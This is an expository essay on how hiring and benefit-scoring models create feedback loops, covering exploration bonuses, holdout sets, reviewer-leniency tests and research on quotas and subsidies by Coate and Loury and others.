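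The Wisconsin records also show how slowly a loop can form. The state refitted the model every year on the five latest groups of students whose graduation outcomes it knew. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Because scores exist only from 2013–14, two of those five groups had never had a score, eight years after the system started. The same loop would form much sooner at an employer that predicts whether people will leave within a year.

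Cutoffs are less useful for studying hiring, because applicants below the cutoff aren't hired and so have no job performance to compare. They also don't help when managers respond gradually, as when training hours fall steadily with predicted risk, because there is no point at which outcomes could jump.

Kentucky combined a cutoff with random assignment. The state scored people claiming unemployment benefits by how long it expected them to need them, and required those with the highest scores to take part in employment and training services. When there were too few places for everyone with the same score, it chose among them at random. *Is The Threat Of Reemployment Services More Effective Than The Services Themselves?* (Black, Smith and colleagues, 2003) found that the requirement shortened time on benefits by about 2.2 weeks and raised later earnings by more than $1,050. Many claimants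 stopped claiming when they learned they would have to attend, before receiving any service.

The high scores were therefore partly self-defeating, though not because of the training. The experiment could show that acting on a score changed the outcome, but explaining why required data on the timing. The reason matters to an agency that wants to fix a loop, because better courses would not have changed the behavior of people who left to avoid them.

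Random assignment is still uncommon in such programs. The Alabama Department of Labor's *RESEA 2026* evaluated a similar system by matching 16,305 participants with an equal number of similar nonparticipants, and credited the state's profiling model with shortening unemployment by about half a week. Matching can balance the characteristics the state records, but not unrecorded ones such as motivation.

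### What ordinary records can show

Experiments are expensive, but an employer can sometimes measure the effect of its scores from the records it already has. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang studied when this is possible. The employer must first log the score each person received, which many datasets omit. It can then fit a second model that predicts the outcome from the person's features and score together. If this model is right, the employer can use it to estimate how the same person would have done with a different score.

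A score is usually a fixed function of the features, so people with the same features always get the same score. This makes it hard to separate the score's effect on performance from the effect of the features themselves. Suppose a model gives workers 4 points per year of experience, and their performance rating is actually 2 points per year of experience plus half their score. A worker with five years of experience gets a score of 20 and a rating of 10 + 10 = 20. Every worker's rating equals 4 points per year of experience, so the records fit the true formula, but they fit equally well if experience is worth 4 points a year and the score has no effect, or if the score determines the whole rating. More records of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations.

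Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the effect of the score can be separated from the effect of the features:

- **The scores contain some randomness.** If the worker with five years of experience happens to get a score of 24, the true formula gives a rating of 22. If scores had no effect, the rating would be 20, and if they determined everything, it would be 24.
- **The scoring formula is more complicated than the real relationship.** If the score depends on the square of experience but experience itself affects ratings in a straight line, any curve in the ratings must come from the score. The employer has to know that the real relationship is the simpler one.
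- **The scores come in categories, such as low, medium and high.** Ratings will then jump between categories, as at a cutoff. To apply the result to people far from the jump, the employer must assume that the effects of the score and the features simply add up.

In simulations based on census income data, the second model predicted well in all three situations when it included the logged scores. When none of the situations applied, including the scores gave worse predictions for a new model than leaving them out, because the second model attributed everything to the score. Logging scores is therefore necessary, but it can mislead an employer that has not checked whether any of the three situations applies. Adding random noise to the scores is the most dependable way to create one of them, and a small amount was enough in the simulations.

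The method also assumes that one person's score doesn't affect another's outcome. This fails if managers have a fixed number of training hours, because extra hours for one worker leave fewer for others. It assumes too that people's features don't change in response to the model, which fails if applicants change their answers to suit an AI evaluator.

Hardt offers a method that needs no experiment and only three successive models. In the earlier ratings example, an employee's score went from 40 to 50 to 55 as the employer retrained. With no penalty on large predictions, the effect of each point of score on the rating is the ratio of the second change to the first:

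β = (55 − 50) / (50 − 40) = 0.5

The part of the rating that doesn't depend on the model is 50 − 0.5 × 40 = 30. After two rounds of retraining, the employer can calculate the final score, 30/(1 − 0.5) = 60, instead of waiting for the scores to settle.

The method works only while the scores are still changing. Once they have reached 60, both changes are zero and the ratio is undefined, so it doesn't work on a system that has been locked in for years. Small errors also matter more as the changes shrink. If the true scores in three rounds were 57.5, 58.75 and 59.375, overestimating the second by one point would change the estimate of β from 0.5 to −0.17.

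Outside changes can distort the estimate as well. Suppose a new training program adds 3 points to everyone's rating after the second model. The third score will be 58 instead of 55, and the calculation will give β = 0.8 and a model-independent part of 18. The predicted settling point will be 90, but the score will actually settle at 66. Hardt notes that the method fails in general if the environment or the response to the model changes between rounds.

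The estimate is most misleading where a small change in belief makes outcomes jump. In the running example, an employer that starts with the belief that 39% of group B is qualified finds 32% in each of the next two rounds. Because the rate doesn't change between those rounds, β is estimated as 0 and the model-independent part as 32%. An employer that trusted this result would conclude that its beliefs had no influence on the group, although a starting belief of 41% would have led to 64%.

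### Lenient and strict reviewers

An employer can use differences between recruiters to check its model's predictions about people it usually rejects. Suppose it assigns applications to recruiters in rotation, so that each gets a similar mix. Out of every 100 applicants, a strict recruiter hires 30, and 21 of them succeed in the job. A lenient recruiter hires 50, and 34 succeed. The lenient recruiter's 20 additional hires include 13 successes, a rate of 65%. If the model had given these borderline applicants a 40% chance of success, its prediction was too low.

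This calculation assumes that the lenient recruiter would accept everyone the strict one would, and that recruiters affect applicants only by accepting or rejecting them. The second assumption fails if a recruiter later supervises the people hired. The method also requires recruiters to use their own judgment, because if they all follow the model, nobody will accept the people it rejects and there will be no difference between recruiters to study. To learn about people whom every recruiter rejects, the employer would have to make trial hires.

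The same idea can test the treatment route if workers end up with different managers by chance, as the cashiers in the French stores did. However, the comparison cannot show whether the managers' use of scores caused any difference.

### Changing a standard that workers can see

Trial placements can show that an untested belief is false. In the running example, however, they would only confirm that 32% of group B is qualified, because everyone in the trial decided whether to train before it began.

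To find the 64% outcome, employers have to change the standard and announce it before workers decide whether to train. If all the employers in a town announced that they would accept unclear results from group B, 64% of the group's members there would train, compared with 32% elsewhere. If the towns were otherwise alike, about 35 workers from each would be enough to detect a difference this large. But towns always differ in other ways, and a new college or a factory closure could affect everyone in one of them. A convincing trial would therefore need several towns with the new standard and several without, chosen at random.

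An employer could also vary the standard over time and keep separate records for each period, since combined records can hide the response to the change. The main difficulty would be that other things change too. Starting the new standard at different sites in different years would help, because a recession would then affect some sites using the old standard and others using the new one.

A trial can reveal a self-fulfilling belief even if it is too small to change it. Suppose one employer controls a tenth of the better jobs and announces the generous standard. The trained share of group B would rise from 32% to 35.2%. That is still below the 40% at which accepting workers with unclear results breaks even, so the employer would lose money on those workers. But the rise would show that the 32% was not fixed. Detecting it would take about 3,400 workers with the new standard and as many without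 it, and the employer would need data on everyone in the group, not only its own applicants.

Such a trial should measure whether people train, for example through course enrollments, as well as how they perform, because performance could also improve if managers treated the new hires better. Enrollments would also be an earlier sign of whether workers were responding to the standard, unless the skill takes years to acquire or depends on choices made at school. A trial could fail because workers did not hear of the new standard or did not believe it would last. The effect would look smaller than it was if workers in the comparison towns could apply for the same jobs.

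### Matching tests to routes

Each test addresses only part of the problem, so an employer has to know which route it suspects before choosing one.

| Route | Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Hide scores from randomly chosen managers | Whether seeing scores changes workers' outcomes | Habits that managers learned from earlier scores; the effect of scores that managers ignore |
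| Treatment | Assign scores or training at random | Whether a score or the training itself changes outcomes | Small effects, and opposite effects that cancel out |
| Treatment | Compare people just above and below a cutoff | The effect of crossing the cutoff | People far from the cutoff; gradual responses |
| Treatment | Log scores and separate their effect from that of the features | How the same person would do with a different score | Scores that are a simple fixed function of the features; effects on other people |
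| Treatment | Compare three successive models | The strength of the model's influence and the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on it | Systems that have already settled; jumps in the response |
| Missing data | Compare lenient and strict reviewers | How borderline applicants would do | People whom every reviewer rejects |
| Missing data | Hire some people below the standard | Untested beliefs that are false | Self-fulfilling beliefs, which the trial confirms |
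| Anticipation | Change the standard at some sites and tell workers in advance | Whether workers' skills depend on the standard | Responses that take longer than the trial; changes that workers don't hear of or believe |

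## Retraining that gathers new evidence

If an employer ran one of these tests, corrected its model and went back to ordinary retraining, the next records would again come mostly from the kinds of people the model already favors. To avoid this, the employer can use retraining to gather the missing evidence, either by choosing some people the model would otherwise reject or by changing which records and labels the next model learns from.

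### How an exploration bonus works

An exploration bonus raises an applicant's rank when the employer has few records of similar people. It uses the same upper confidence bound as Komiyama and Noda's hiring subsidy, but the employer adds it to its own ranking and no money changes hands:

ranking score = estimated chance of success + α × bonus

With a single feature x, the bonus is

bonus = |x − x̄| / √V

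where x̄ is the feature's average and V is the sum of squared differences from that average over all past records. Unusual applicants get a larger bonus, and it shrinks as records of people like them accumulate. Setting α to 1.96 makes the ranking score the top of a 95% confidence interval. With many features, a matrix takes the place of V and allows for features that tend to occur together.

Suppose a firm has interviewed 1,000 people, 100 of them theater graduates, and hired 10% of the theater graduates and 20% of the others. If x is 1 for theater graduates and 0 for everyone else, x̄ is 0.1 and V is 90. After multiplying by 1.96, the bonus is 18.6 percentage points for a theater graduate and 2.1 for anyone else. Adding the bonus to the hiring rate gives theater graduates a score of 28.6% and the others 22.1%, so theater graduates get the next interviews. If the firm interviews 100 more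 theater graduates and again hires 10%, their score falls to 22.5%, just below the others' 22.8%, and the firm stops favoring them. If the additional interviews had raised their estimated rate to 25%, they would have stayed ahead even without a bonus.

### A comparison on 88,666 applications

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, applied this method to 88,666 applications that a Fortune 500 company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés alone, yet only about 10% of interviews led to a hire.

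The economists trained a model on the 2,617 interviews from 2016 and 2017 to predict whether an interviewed applicant would receive and accept an offer. They ran two versions on the 39,947 applications from 2018 and 2019. The standard version picked the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired, and the exploration version added the bonus. Both picked as many people each month as the recruiters had, and the economists refitted both after every 100 applicants. They also tried an exploration version without data on race, ethnicity or gender, and a standard version with a quota that kept the mix of selected applicants close to that of the applicant pool.

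| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploration model | 24.3% | 27% |
| Exploration model without demographic data | 14% | Slightly below 27% |
| Standard model with a quota | About 13%, as in the applicant pool | About 10% |

Both main versions also chose more women than the recruiters did. Li and colleagues think the quota did poorly because it applied to each batch of 100 applicants, even though strong candidates from any group do not arrive at a steady rate.

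The company had never interviewed many of the applicants the models chose, so the economists had to infer how they would have done. They first compared only applicants the company had interviewed, using another model fitted to the recruiters' choices. When this model and the standard model ranked applicants differently, the company had hired 17% to 20% of those the standard model ranked higher and 5% to 8% of those the recruiter model ranked higher. But this comparison left out applicants who were never interviewed, and recruiters might have been good at screening out the hopeless ones.

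The second method, which produced the hiring rates in the table, gives more weight to interviewed applicants whom recruiters were unlikely to choose. If recruiters interview one in twenty people with certain features, each one interviewed counts as twenty. This works only if the data include everything important that recruiters knew about applicants. That is plausible here because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond the standardized information that the models also used.

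The third method dropped that assumption and used the chance assignment of applicants to lenient or strict recruiters. People who passed a strict recruiter were no more likely to be hired than those who passed a lenient one. Among applicants who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient, those with high scores from either model were more likely to be hired. High scorers on the exploration model were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic, while high scorers on the standard model were less likely.

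All three methods indicate that both models would have chosen better than the recruiters, by the company's own standard. The evidence that exploration corrected mistaken predictions is weaker. Li and colleagues saw no sign that either model learned much during the sixteen months, partly because they could add an outcome only when the recruiters had interviewed the applicant the model selected. The share of Black and Hispanic applicants among the exploration model's selections did not decline over time, which suggests that their results were good enough for the model to keep selecting applicants from these groups.

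To see how the models learn, the economists simulated a steady rise in the quality of Black applicants until all of them would be hired. The exploration model detected the change much sooner than the standard one. When they simulated a fall in a minority group's quality, the exploration model selected far fewer members of that group. The bonus therefore gives a group's applicants a chance to be evaluated but doesn't guarantee the group a share of the interviews.

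Another limit is that the exploration model learns from extra interviews whether the company's managers would hire someone, not whether that person would do the job well. If managers wrongly believe that theater graduates make poor analysts, they will turn them down at interview, and the model will learn their mistake. Only 296 people in the 2016 and 2017 data had performance ratings. Among these hires, higher scores from either model tended to go with better ratings, though the relationship was often not statistically significant.

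### Trials in live hiring

Li and colleagues found no reports of firms using exploration methods in hiring, and no employer seems to have published a live trial of one since. Research continues, mostly in theory and simulation. *Sequential Hiring of Contingent Workers Through Learning-Based Optimization* (Lee, Chao and Duenyas, 2026) adapts exploration methods for firms that hire temporary workers, who cost money to replace and may not be free to start at once. Its policy outperformed the alternatives, but only in numerical experiments.

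The closest live trial relied on unplanned exploration. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment at a large company hiring software engineers, where an algorithm trained on past interviews overrode the résumé screeners in randomly chosen cases. Candidates picked only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer than those the screeners also picked, and 18% more likely to accept it. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Many lacked elite degrees, referrals or experience.

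The algorithm could identify these candidates because the screeners, who usually passed over such people, sometimes interviewed one, and the results went into the training data. Cowgill shows in a model that an algorithm can remove a past bias only if the biased decisions were random enough, and otherwise reproduces it or makes it worse. Screeners may stop producing this accidental evidence once an algorithm is in use, because those who saw its judgment in the experiment deferred to it. An employer that automates its screening may therefore need deliberate exploration more than it did before.

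Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2025), in *Behavioral Measures Improve AI Hiring*, compared loan officers hired by an algorithm with those hired by managers and found the algorithm marginally more efficient. The algorithm was trained only on people the lender had already hired and had no exploration bonus, but the researchers checked that it still worked for new applicants.

Trial hiring has worked on an online marketplace. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) hired 952 randomly chosen workers and gave them public evaluations. The workers came from 3,767 who had applied for ten-hour data-entry jobs at $3 an hour or less, according to Pallais's registration of the trial. Being hired substantially improved their later employment, and under plausible assumptions the benefits to the market exceeded the cost. *Matching in Labor Marketplaces*, which estimates the effects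 of different hiring policies from 1.2 million decisions, also favors trying new workers. However, trying out a salaried engineer would cost far more than ten hours of data entry.

Public agencies can randomize too. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) describes a French experiment in which 18,947 jobseekers in 2022 and 30,973 in 2023 agreed to receive job recommendations from randomly assigned algorithms. An agency could use the same design to observe outcomes for recommendations that its usual algorithm would not have made.

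### When trial placements only confirm the belief

In the running example, trial placements would only confirm what employers already believe about group B, and the employer would lose about 0.24 on average from each one (0.585 × 1 − 0.415 × 2). An employer using the upper confidence bound would continue the trial only while the break-even rate of two-thirds remained plausible. After about 140 placements, the top of the 95% confidence interval would drop below two-thirds and the trial would end, leaving the employer more certain of its belief than before.

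Trial placements can change the belief only if workers expect them. Suppose members of group B know that employers will place a share e of the workers with unclear results. A qualified worker then has a 0.4 + 0.6e chance of the better job, and an unqualified worker has a 0.2e chance. The skill is worth 0.8 × (0.4 + 0.4e) = 0.32 + 0.32e to a worker. Because training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of workers who train is also 0.32 + 0.32e.

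| Share of unclear cases placed (e) | Share of group B who train | Employer's average gain or loss on each such placement, once workers respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32% | −0.24 |
| 10% | 35.2% | −0.14 |
| 20% | 38.4% | −0.05 |
| 25% | 40% | 0 |
| 30% | 41.6% | +0.04 |
| 100% | 64% | +0.53 |

Below 25%, the placements lose money even after workers have responded, so an employer that retrains on the results will keep its strict standard. Above 25%, they make money, so retraining relaxes the standard for all unclear cases, and the share of workers who train rises to 64%.

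An exploration bonus is badly suited to this task. It shrinks as evidence comes in, and applicants don't normally know it exists, so it gives them no reason to train.

If employers instead announce a lasting commitment to the easier standard and workers believe it, 64% of workers train. Employers then accept unclear results out of self-interest, so the commitment has to hold only until workers have responded. The easier standard is also the optimal point, meaning the policy chosen by an employer that takes workers' response into account.

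To optimize in this way, an employer has to know how workers respond, and it can learn this only by announcing different policies. If placing 10% of unclear cases raised the trained share from 32% to 35.2%, a straight line through the two figures would correctly predict a trained share of 40% when a quarter of unclear cases are placed and 64% when all of them are. The line is straight only because the example spreads training costs evenly. Real employers would need to try more than one acceptance rate, and they should judge the results by successful placements, not by the model's accuracy.

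### Changing what the model learns from

When a prediction changes how workers are treated, an employer needs to know how they would do without the model's influence. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose that hospitals withhold risk scores from the doctors of a random group of patients and fit each new model to that group alone. The company with the commuters could leave a random tenth of new hires unscored and give them all the usual forty hours of training. Commuters in that group would quit at about the same rate as everyone else, so the next model, fit to that group, would no longer link commuting to quitting.

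Holdout groups are useful even when scores lead to more help. Adapting a medical example from Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, suppose an employee has a 50% chance of quitting without support and a 10% chance with full support. Ordinary retraining could settle on a score of 30%, because that score would bring the employee half the support, which would lower the risk to 30%. A model fitted to a holdout group would keep predicting the 50% risk without support.

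The employer can't use people who had a score but got the usual treatment as the holdout group, since managers may have had reasons for treating them differently. A larger holdout group makes the next model more accurate but leaves more people without whatever benefit the scores bring. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that with a well-chosen group size, the combined loss from model errors and missed benefits grows no faster than about the two-thirds power of the population, so eight times as many people would mean only about four times the loss. A holdout group doesn't help on the missing-data route, because rejected applicants still have no outcomes, or on the anticipation route, because people in the group decided whether to train before they entered it.

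According to Li and colleagues, it is common to count rejected applicants as failures. Stopping this practice is the easiest correction for the missing-data route. Suppose recruiters interview 10% of applicants who call themselves intuitive and hire 40% of those, and interview 30% of analytical applicants and hire 20% of those. If every rejection counts as a failure, the success rates are 4% and 6%, and the model ranks analytical applicants higher. If the model is trained only on interviewed applicants, the rates are 40% and 20%, and it ranks intuitive applicants higher.

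Even then, the people interviewed may not be typical of all applicants. A developer can give more weight to the kinds of people recruiters seldom choose, as Li and colleagues did when they evaluated their models. They knew of no commercial hiring product that corrected for selection in any way. Weighting can't help if the employer never interviews a certain kind of person, because there are no interview results to weight. The employer then has to explore by interviewing some of those people.

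Better labels help mainly with the treatment route, where a prediction affects how people are treated. The interviewers in Cowgill's experiment did not know whether the algorithm or a screener had chosen a candidate, so the algorithm's choice could not bias their evaluations. An employer could similarly give everyone the same training and use a work test at the end as the label, before managers have had time to treat people differently. This label would miss anything that matters only later in the job. *Improving AI Hiring*, a summary of the loan-officer study, reports that the study's label was whether someone qualified for a bonus within a year. That is harder for a manager to distort than a rating, but it may still depend on the clients a manager assigns.

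The employer could also record how it treated each person and have the model predict how each would do if everyone were treated the same. The commuters' company could not do this with last year's records alone, because every commuter got ten hours of training and everyone else got forty. It would first have to give some commuters forty hours. This is also exploration, but the company varies the training rather than whom it hires.

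### Cost, law and delay

The exploration that Li and colleagues studied takes staff time for interviews, and each trial placement in the running example costs the employer 0.24. *Superstars and Mediocrities* (Terviö, 2009) explains why firms may try out too few newcomers. If a worker's performance on the job makes their talent public, rivals can bid for the successful workers. If workers also can't commit to staying or pay for their own trial, firms overpay for known but mediocre workers. Pallais's marketplace had the same problem because public evaluations mainly benefited the workers and their later employers.

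Trial placements can also harm workers. In the running example, 41.5% of the first trial placements put an unqualified person in a job, and some of those people may have given up another job. Other applicants may lose a place to someone with a lower estimate. Cowgill notes that people sometimes regard deliberate randomization as taboo or unethical. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that a holdout group limits the harm from poor predictions to a few people, while every alternative they consider gives everyone inaccurate scores. This argument is strong when people without scores still get good standard treatment, but weaker for trial hires who are likely to fail. An exploration bonus at least avoids randomization, because it ranks applicants by a fixed rule.

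A bonus that depends on race or gender raises a legal problem. American law covers both treating applicants differently because of race or sex and producing very different success rates between groups, and Li and colleagues describe similar rules in the European Union. Their model without demographic data avoids the most direct form of different treatment. It still chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had, but far fewer than the full exploration model. It also chose many more Asian applicants (63%, up from 43%), because being Asian no longer counted as a common feature and their work and education made them look more distinctive. Without demographic data, a model also can't learn that it misreads one group's résumés. Bonuses for uncommon degrees or long commutes are easier to defend, though such features may be closely linked to race.

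The more slowly workers respond, the longer a commitment must last. Suppose that all employers adopt the easier standard for group B, but only new jobseekers, a tenth of the group each year, take it into account when deciding whether to train. The trained share would be 32% in the first year, 35.2% in the second, 38.4% in the third and 41.6% in the fourth. Employers would lose 0.08, 0.048 and 0.016 per member of the group on unclear cases in the first three years, begin to gain in the fourth and recover their losses by the end of the sixth. If the skill depended on choices made at school, the losses would last longer. An employer that reviewed the policy after three years would see only losses on these placements, even though the trained share had risen each year.

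## Quotas, subsidies and equal standards

A government can stop employers from abandoning an easier standard too soon by requiring all of them to change at the same time and to maintain the change. The outcome depends on what the rule requires of employers, because workers respond to it too.

### Equal placement rates

In *Will Affirmative Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes*, Coate and Loury study a quota that requires employers to place the same share of each group in the better job. In the running example, employers without a quota place 71.2% of the trusted group W and 12.8% of the distrusted group B. Suppose B makes up 10% of workers. If employers place every B worker with an unclear test result, B's placement rate rises to 45.6%. To reach 71.2%, they also have to place 47% of the B workers who fail the test, at a cost of 2 each. They could instead turn away W workers with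 unclear results, at a cost of only about 0.53 each. But there are nine W workers for every B worker, so turning away nine W workers closes the gap only as much as placing one more B worker. Placing failing workers is cheaper as long as B is less than about a fifth of the workforce.

Coate and Loury call this patronizing the group. A member of B who has the skill is now certain to get the better job, and one without it has a 58% chance. Training is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.42, or about 0.34, and 33.9% of the group train, up from 32%. In the next round employers need to place slightly fewer failing workers, so 34.8% train. The share rises gradually to 36% and stays there. In this patronizing equilibrium, employers hold B to a lower standard and correctly believe it is less qualified. Accepting unclear results is only worthwhile for employers when at least 40% of the group is trained, so they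 will refuse them again when the quota ends, and the share will return to 32%.

The quota helps members of B while it lasts. After training costs, they average 0.505 each, compared with 0.051 before the quota and 0.365 in group W. Employers pay for this, losing 0.344 per member of B, whereas before they gained 0.128. The quota works well as a way of moving income to the group, but it has to be permanent.

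The result depends on how attractive the skill is. The table changes only the reward for the better job.

| Reward | Share of W who train | Share of B who train before the quota | Under the quota, eventually | After the quota ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 48% | 24% | 48% | 48% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 72% | 36% | 28% | 36% |

In the top row, employers comply by placing more members of B only if B makes up less than about 9% of workers. With a reward of 0.6, B's share passes 40% in the fourth round, and employers then accept its unclear results without a quota. With a reward of 0.9, the quota worsens the belief about B.

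Coate and Loury's rough rule is that a quota will remove the stereotype if the test is a weak indicator of whether a worker has the skill, or if training would cost the average worker more than the skill is worth even under the most encouraging standard. The top row meets the second condition, because the average training cost is 0.5 and the skill is worth at most 0.48. They also prove that patronizing equilibria can arise with a continuous test, not only with a three-result test. This can happen when the distrusted group is small enough and a somewhat stricter standard would draw so many more workers into training that employers would place more people.

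With a reward of 0.8, an exact quota even undermines existing equality. Suppose 64% of each group trains, and then B's share slips to 63%. Without a quota, employers would keep accepting B's unclear results and its share would return to 64%. With the quota, they have to place 2.7% of B's failing workers to keep the rates equal, so only 62.3% of B trains in the next round, and the share keeps falling until it reaches 36%.

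A looser quota avoids this in the example. If employers only had to place B at 80% of W's rate, the ratio that American regulators look for, they would accept B's unclear results and about a fifth of its failures. Just over half of B would then train. In the next round, employers would meet the quota without placing anyone who failed, and the share who train would rise to 64% and stay there after the quota ended. Unlike the stricter quota, the looser one stops affecting employers once B has improved. How loose a real quota would need to be depends on the test and on training costs, which a regulator is unlikely to know.

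A quota can also widen a skill gap that stereotypes did not cause. If group B has worse schools, which make the skill harder to acquire, fewer of its members will train even when employers treat everyone alike. Coate and Loury show that when standards are already so low that lowering them further discourages training, a modest quota for B narrows the gap in placements but widens the gap in skill. When standards are high, the same quota narrows both gaps.

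### Paying employers or paying workers

A government could pay employers a subsidy for each member of B they place in the better job. In the running example, a subsidy of 0.25 would just cover the average loss of 0.24 on an unclear result from B. Employers would accept unclear results, 64% of the group would train, and the government could then stop paying. With a subsidy above 2, employers would profit from placing everyone in the better job, so nobody would have a reason to train.

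The example makes employer subsidies look safer than they are because its test allows only a few possible standards. With a continuous test, each increase in the subsidy lowers the standard a little. Coate and Loury show that if W's standard is already so low that lowering it would discourage training, no employer subsidy can equalize employers' beliefs about the two groups while it is being paid. In that case, a large subsidy can also leave B with fewer trained workers than before.

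Coate and Loury prefer to pay the workers. Suppose each member of B who gets the better job receives slightly more than 0.2 on top of the usual 0.8. Even if employers still refuse unclear results, the skill is now worth just over 0.4, so just over 40% of the group train and employers start to accept unclear results. The government can then phase out the payment, and the share who train settles at 64%. Because only people who get the job receive the payment, it raises the value of the skill whatever standard employers set. The payment fails if employers place nobody from the group in that job, because workers then have no chance of earning it. Coate and Loury think only a quota, among these policies, could make progress in that case.

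### The same standard for the same result

The government could also require employers to treat workers with the same test result equally, whatever their group. If B is 10% of workers, 60.8% of the combined workforce is qualified and 82% of unclear results come from qualified workers, so employers accept workers with unclear results from both groups. They lose 0.08 per member of B in the first round, or 0.008 per worker overall. Once members of B learn of the change, 64% of them train. Nobody who fails the test gets the better job, so the rule doesn't reduce the value of the skill as an exact quota does. Employers also have no reason to change their behavior if the government later repeals the rule.

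In the example, the outcome is very different if B makes up more than 75% of workers, as it might in a particular town or occupation. At 80%, the combined qualified share would fall to 38.4%. Employers would then refuse unclear results from everyone, and W's qualified share would fall to 32%, the same as B's. The groups would be equal, but W would face a harder standard and B would not face an easier one. To avoid this, the government would have to specify the standard, not just require that it be the same for both groups.

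Coate and Loury set this rule aside as unenforceable, because a regulator would have to see everything the employer relied on in each case. They give the example of an outsider trying to judge whether a university applied the same standard in two tenure decisions. Craig and Fryer (2017), in *Complementary Bias*, reject the rule for the same reason, saying that regulators would essentially have to sit in on every interview.

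This objection is weaker when employers use scoring models. If an employer logs each applicant's features, score and outcome, along with the standard in force, a regulator can check whether people with the same score got the same decision. The regulator can also change an applicant's recorded group, rerun the model and see whether the score changes. Neither check covers an interview after the scoring or a manager's decision to overrule the score. The rule also depends on a result meaning the same thing in both groups. In Liu and colleagues' model, a single rule for everyone could favor the group whose résumés happened to suit it.

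Stand-ins for group membership are a harder problem, because a model that isn't given workers' groups may rely on something closely linked to them. Suppose that out of 1,000 workers, 100 belong to B, and that 90 of them live in the same neighborhood as 20 members of W. Only 37.8% of the people in that neighborhood are qualified, so a model that uses addresses will mark down their unclear results. All 110 residents, including the 20 members of W, will then have the weaker incentive to train, and 32% of them will do so. Everyone with the same address and the same test result gets the same treatment, but the stereotype now applies to the neighborhood instead of the group.

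In the example, a stand-in does this whenever more than three quarters of the people who share it belong to B. Coate and Loury mention work by the economist Shelly Lundberg on two kinds of equal-opportunity rules for pay. One requires pay to depend on a given set of worker characteristics in the same way for every group, and the other forbids characteristics that may stand in for race or sex. If the permitted characteristics included addresses, the first kind of rule would not help the neighborhood's residents. The second kind would help them, but it could also exclude characteristics that help predict skill.

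### Laboratory tests of quotas

Few employers adopt and then drop a quota under conditions that economists can compare, so the evidence on patronizing comes from laboratories. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) had a computer play the employers in *Experimenting with affirmative action*. They easily reproduced most features of the case in which a quota ends the stereotype, but participants did not behave as predicted in the patronizing case.

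Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013), in *Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota*, extended the design by later removing the quota. They recruited 90 students in Melbourne to play members of the distrusted group. In each round, a participant saw a randomly drawn cost between 0 and 100 points and decided whether to pay it to acquire the skill. The better job paid 150 points and the ordinary one 50. Participants played 10 rounds without a quota, 15 with one and 10 after it ended. The instructions described an "investment game" and did not mention discrimination or quotas, so participants could notice a policy change only through their chances of getting the better job.

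Each participant faced one of three settings, chosen so that the theory predicted a different effect of the quota in each. The table gives the share of decisions to invest, with the predicted share in brackets.

| Predicted effect of the quota | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype disappears | 45.0% (10%) | 50.9% (40%) | 48.0% (40%) |
| Stereotype shrinks but persists | 41.0% (10%) | 35.6% (20%) | 31.0% (10%) |
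| Stereotype worsens | 59.0% (40%) | 45.8% (20%) | 48.3% (40%) |

Participants invested far more than the theory predicted in almost every case, and they tended to invest less as the rounds went by. In the third setting (bottom row), investment fell by 13 points when the quota began. After allowing for the downward trend, Feltovich and colleagues estimate that introducing the quota increased investment in the first two settings and had no clear effect in the third. The clearer evidence that a quota can discourage training is that removing it increased investment in the third setting, as the theory predicts.

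In the top row, participants chose to invest in 45% of decisions before the quota, more than the 40% that the computer assumed for the trusted group. A human employer would have noticed, but the experiment kept the computer's assumed rate for these participants at 10% throughout those rounds. Feltovich and colleagues suggest that if real workers also invest this readily, employers' stereotypes could erode even where the theory says they should last. They also acknowledge that participants may have invested partly because they knew they were being watched, or because conditions kept changing.

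### Laboratory tests of temporary subsidies

Dianat and colleagues tested with human employers whether a temporary subsidy has a lasting effect. Higher starting costs had led employers to hire purple workers less often than green ones. The experimenters then paid employers extra for each purple worker they hired, and withdrew the payment for the final ten rounds.

| Subsidy per purple hire | Purple workers who invested before, during and after | Purple workers hired before, during and after |
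|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens for 10 rounds | 50%, 65%, 48% | 52%, 70%, 42% |
| 900 tokens for 10 rounds | 58%, 69%, 59% | 54%, 86%, 52% |
| 200 tokens for 20 rounds | 75%, 88%, 67% | 63%, 85%, 63% |

All three subsidies roughly closed the gap with green workers or reversed it while they lasted. Afterwards, employers hired purple workers about as often as before, or less often. Even the 900-token subsidy brought no lasting improvement. It made hiring a purple worker profitable whether or not the worker had invested, so it was as strong an incentive as the high costs that had created the gap, and it lasted just as long.

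Dianat and colleagues regard the 20-round subsidy as a partial exception, because the gap in hiring afterwards was only eight points (71% for green workers and 63% for purple) and only weakly significant. But the gap narrowed because employers hired green workers less often than before the subsidy, down from 83%, while they hired purple workers exactly as often. Purple workers in these sessions had also invested a good deal before the subsidy began. The evidence that a longer subsidy does more lasting good is therefore weak.

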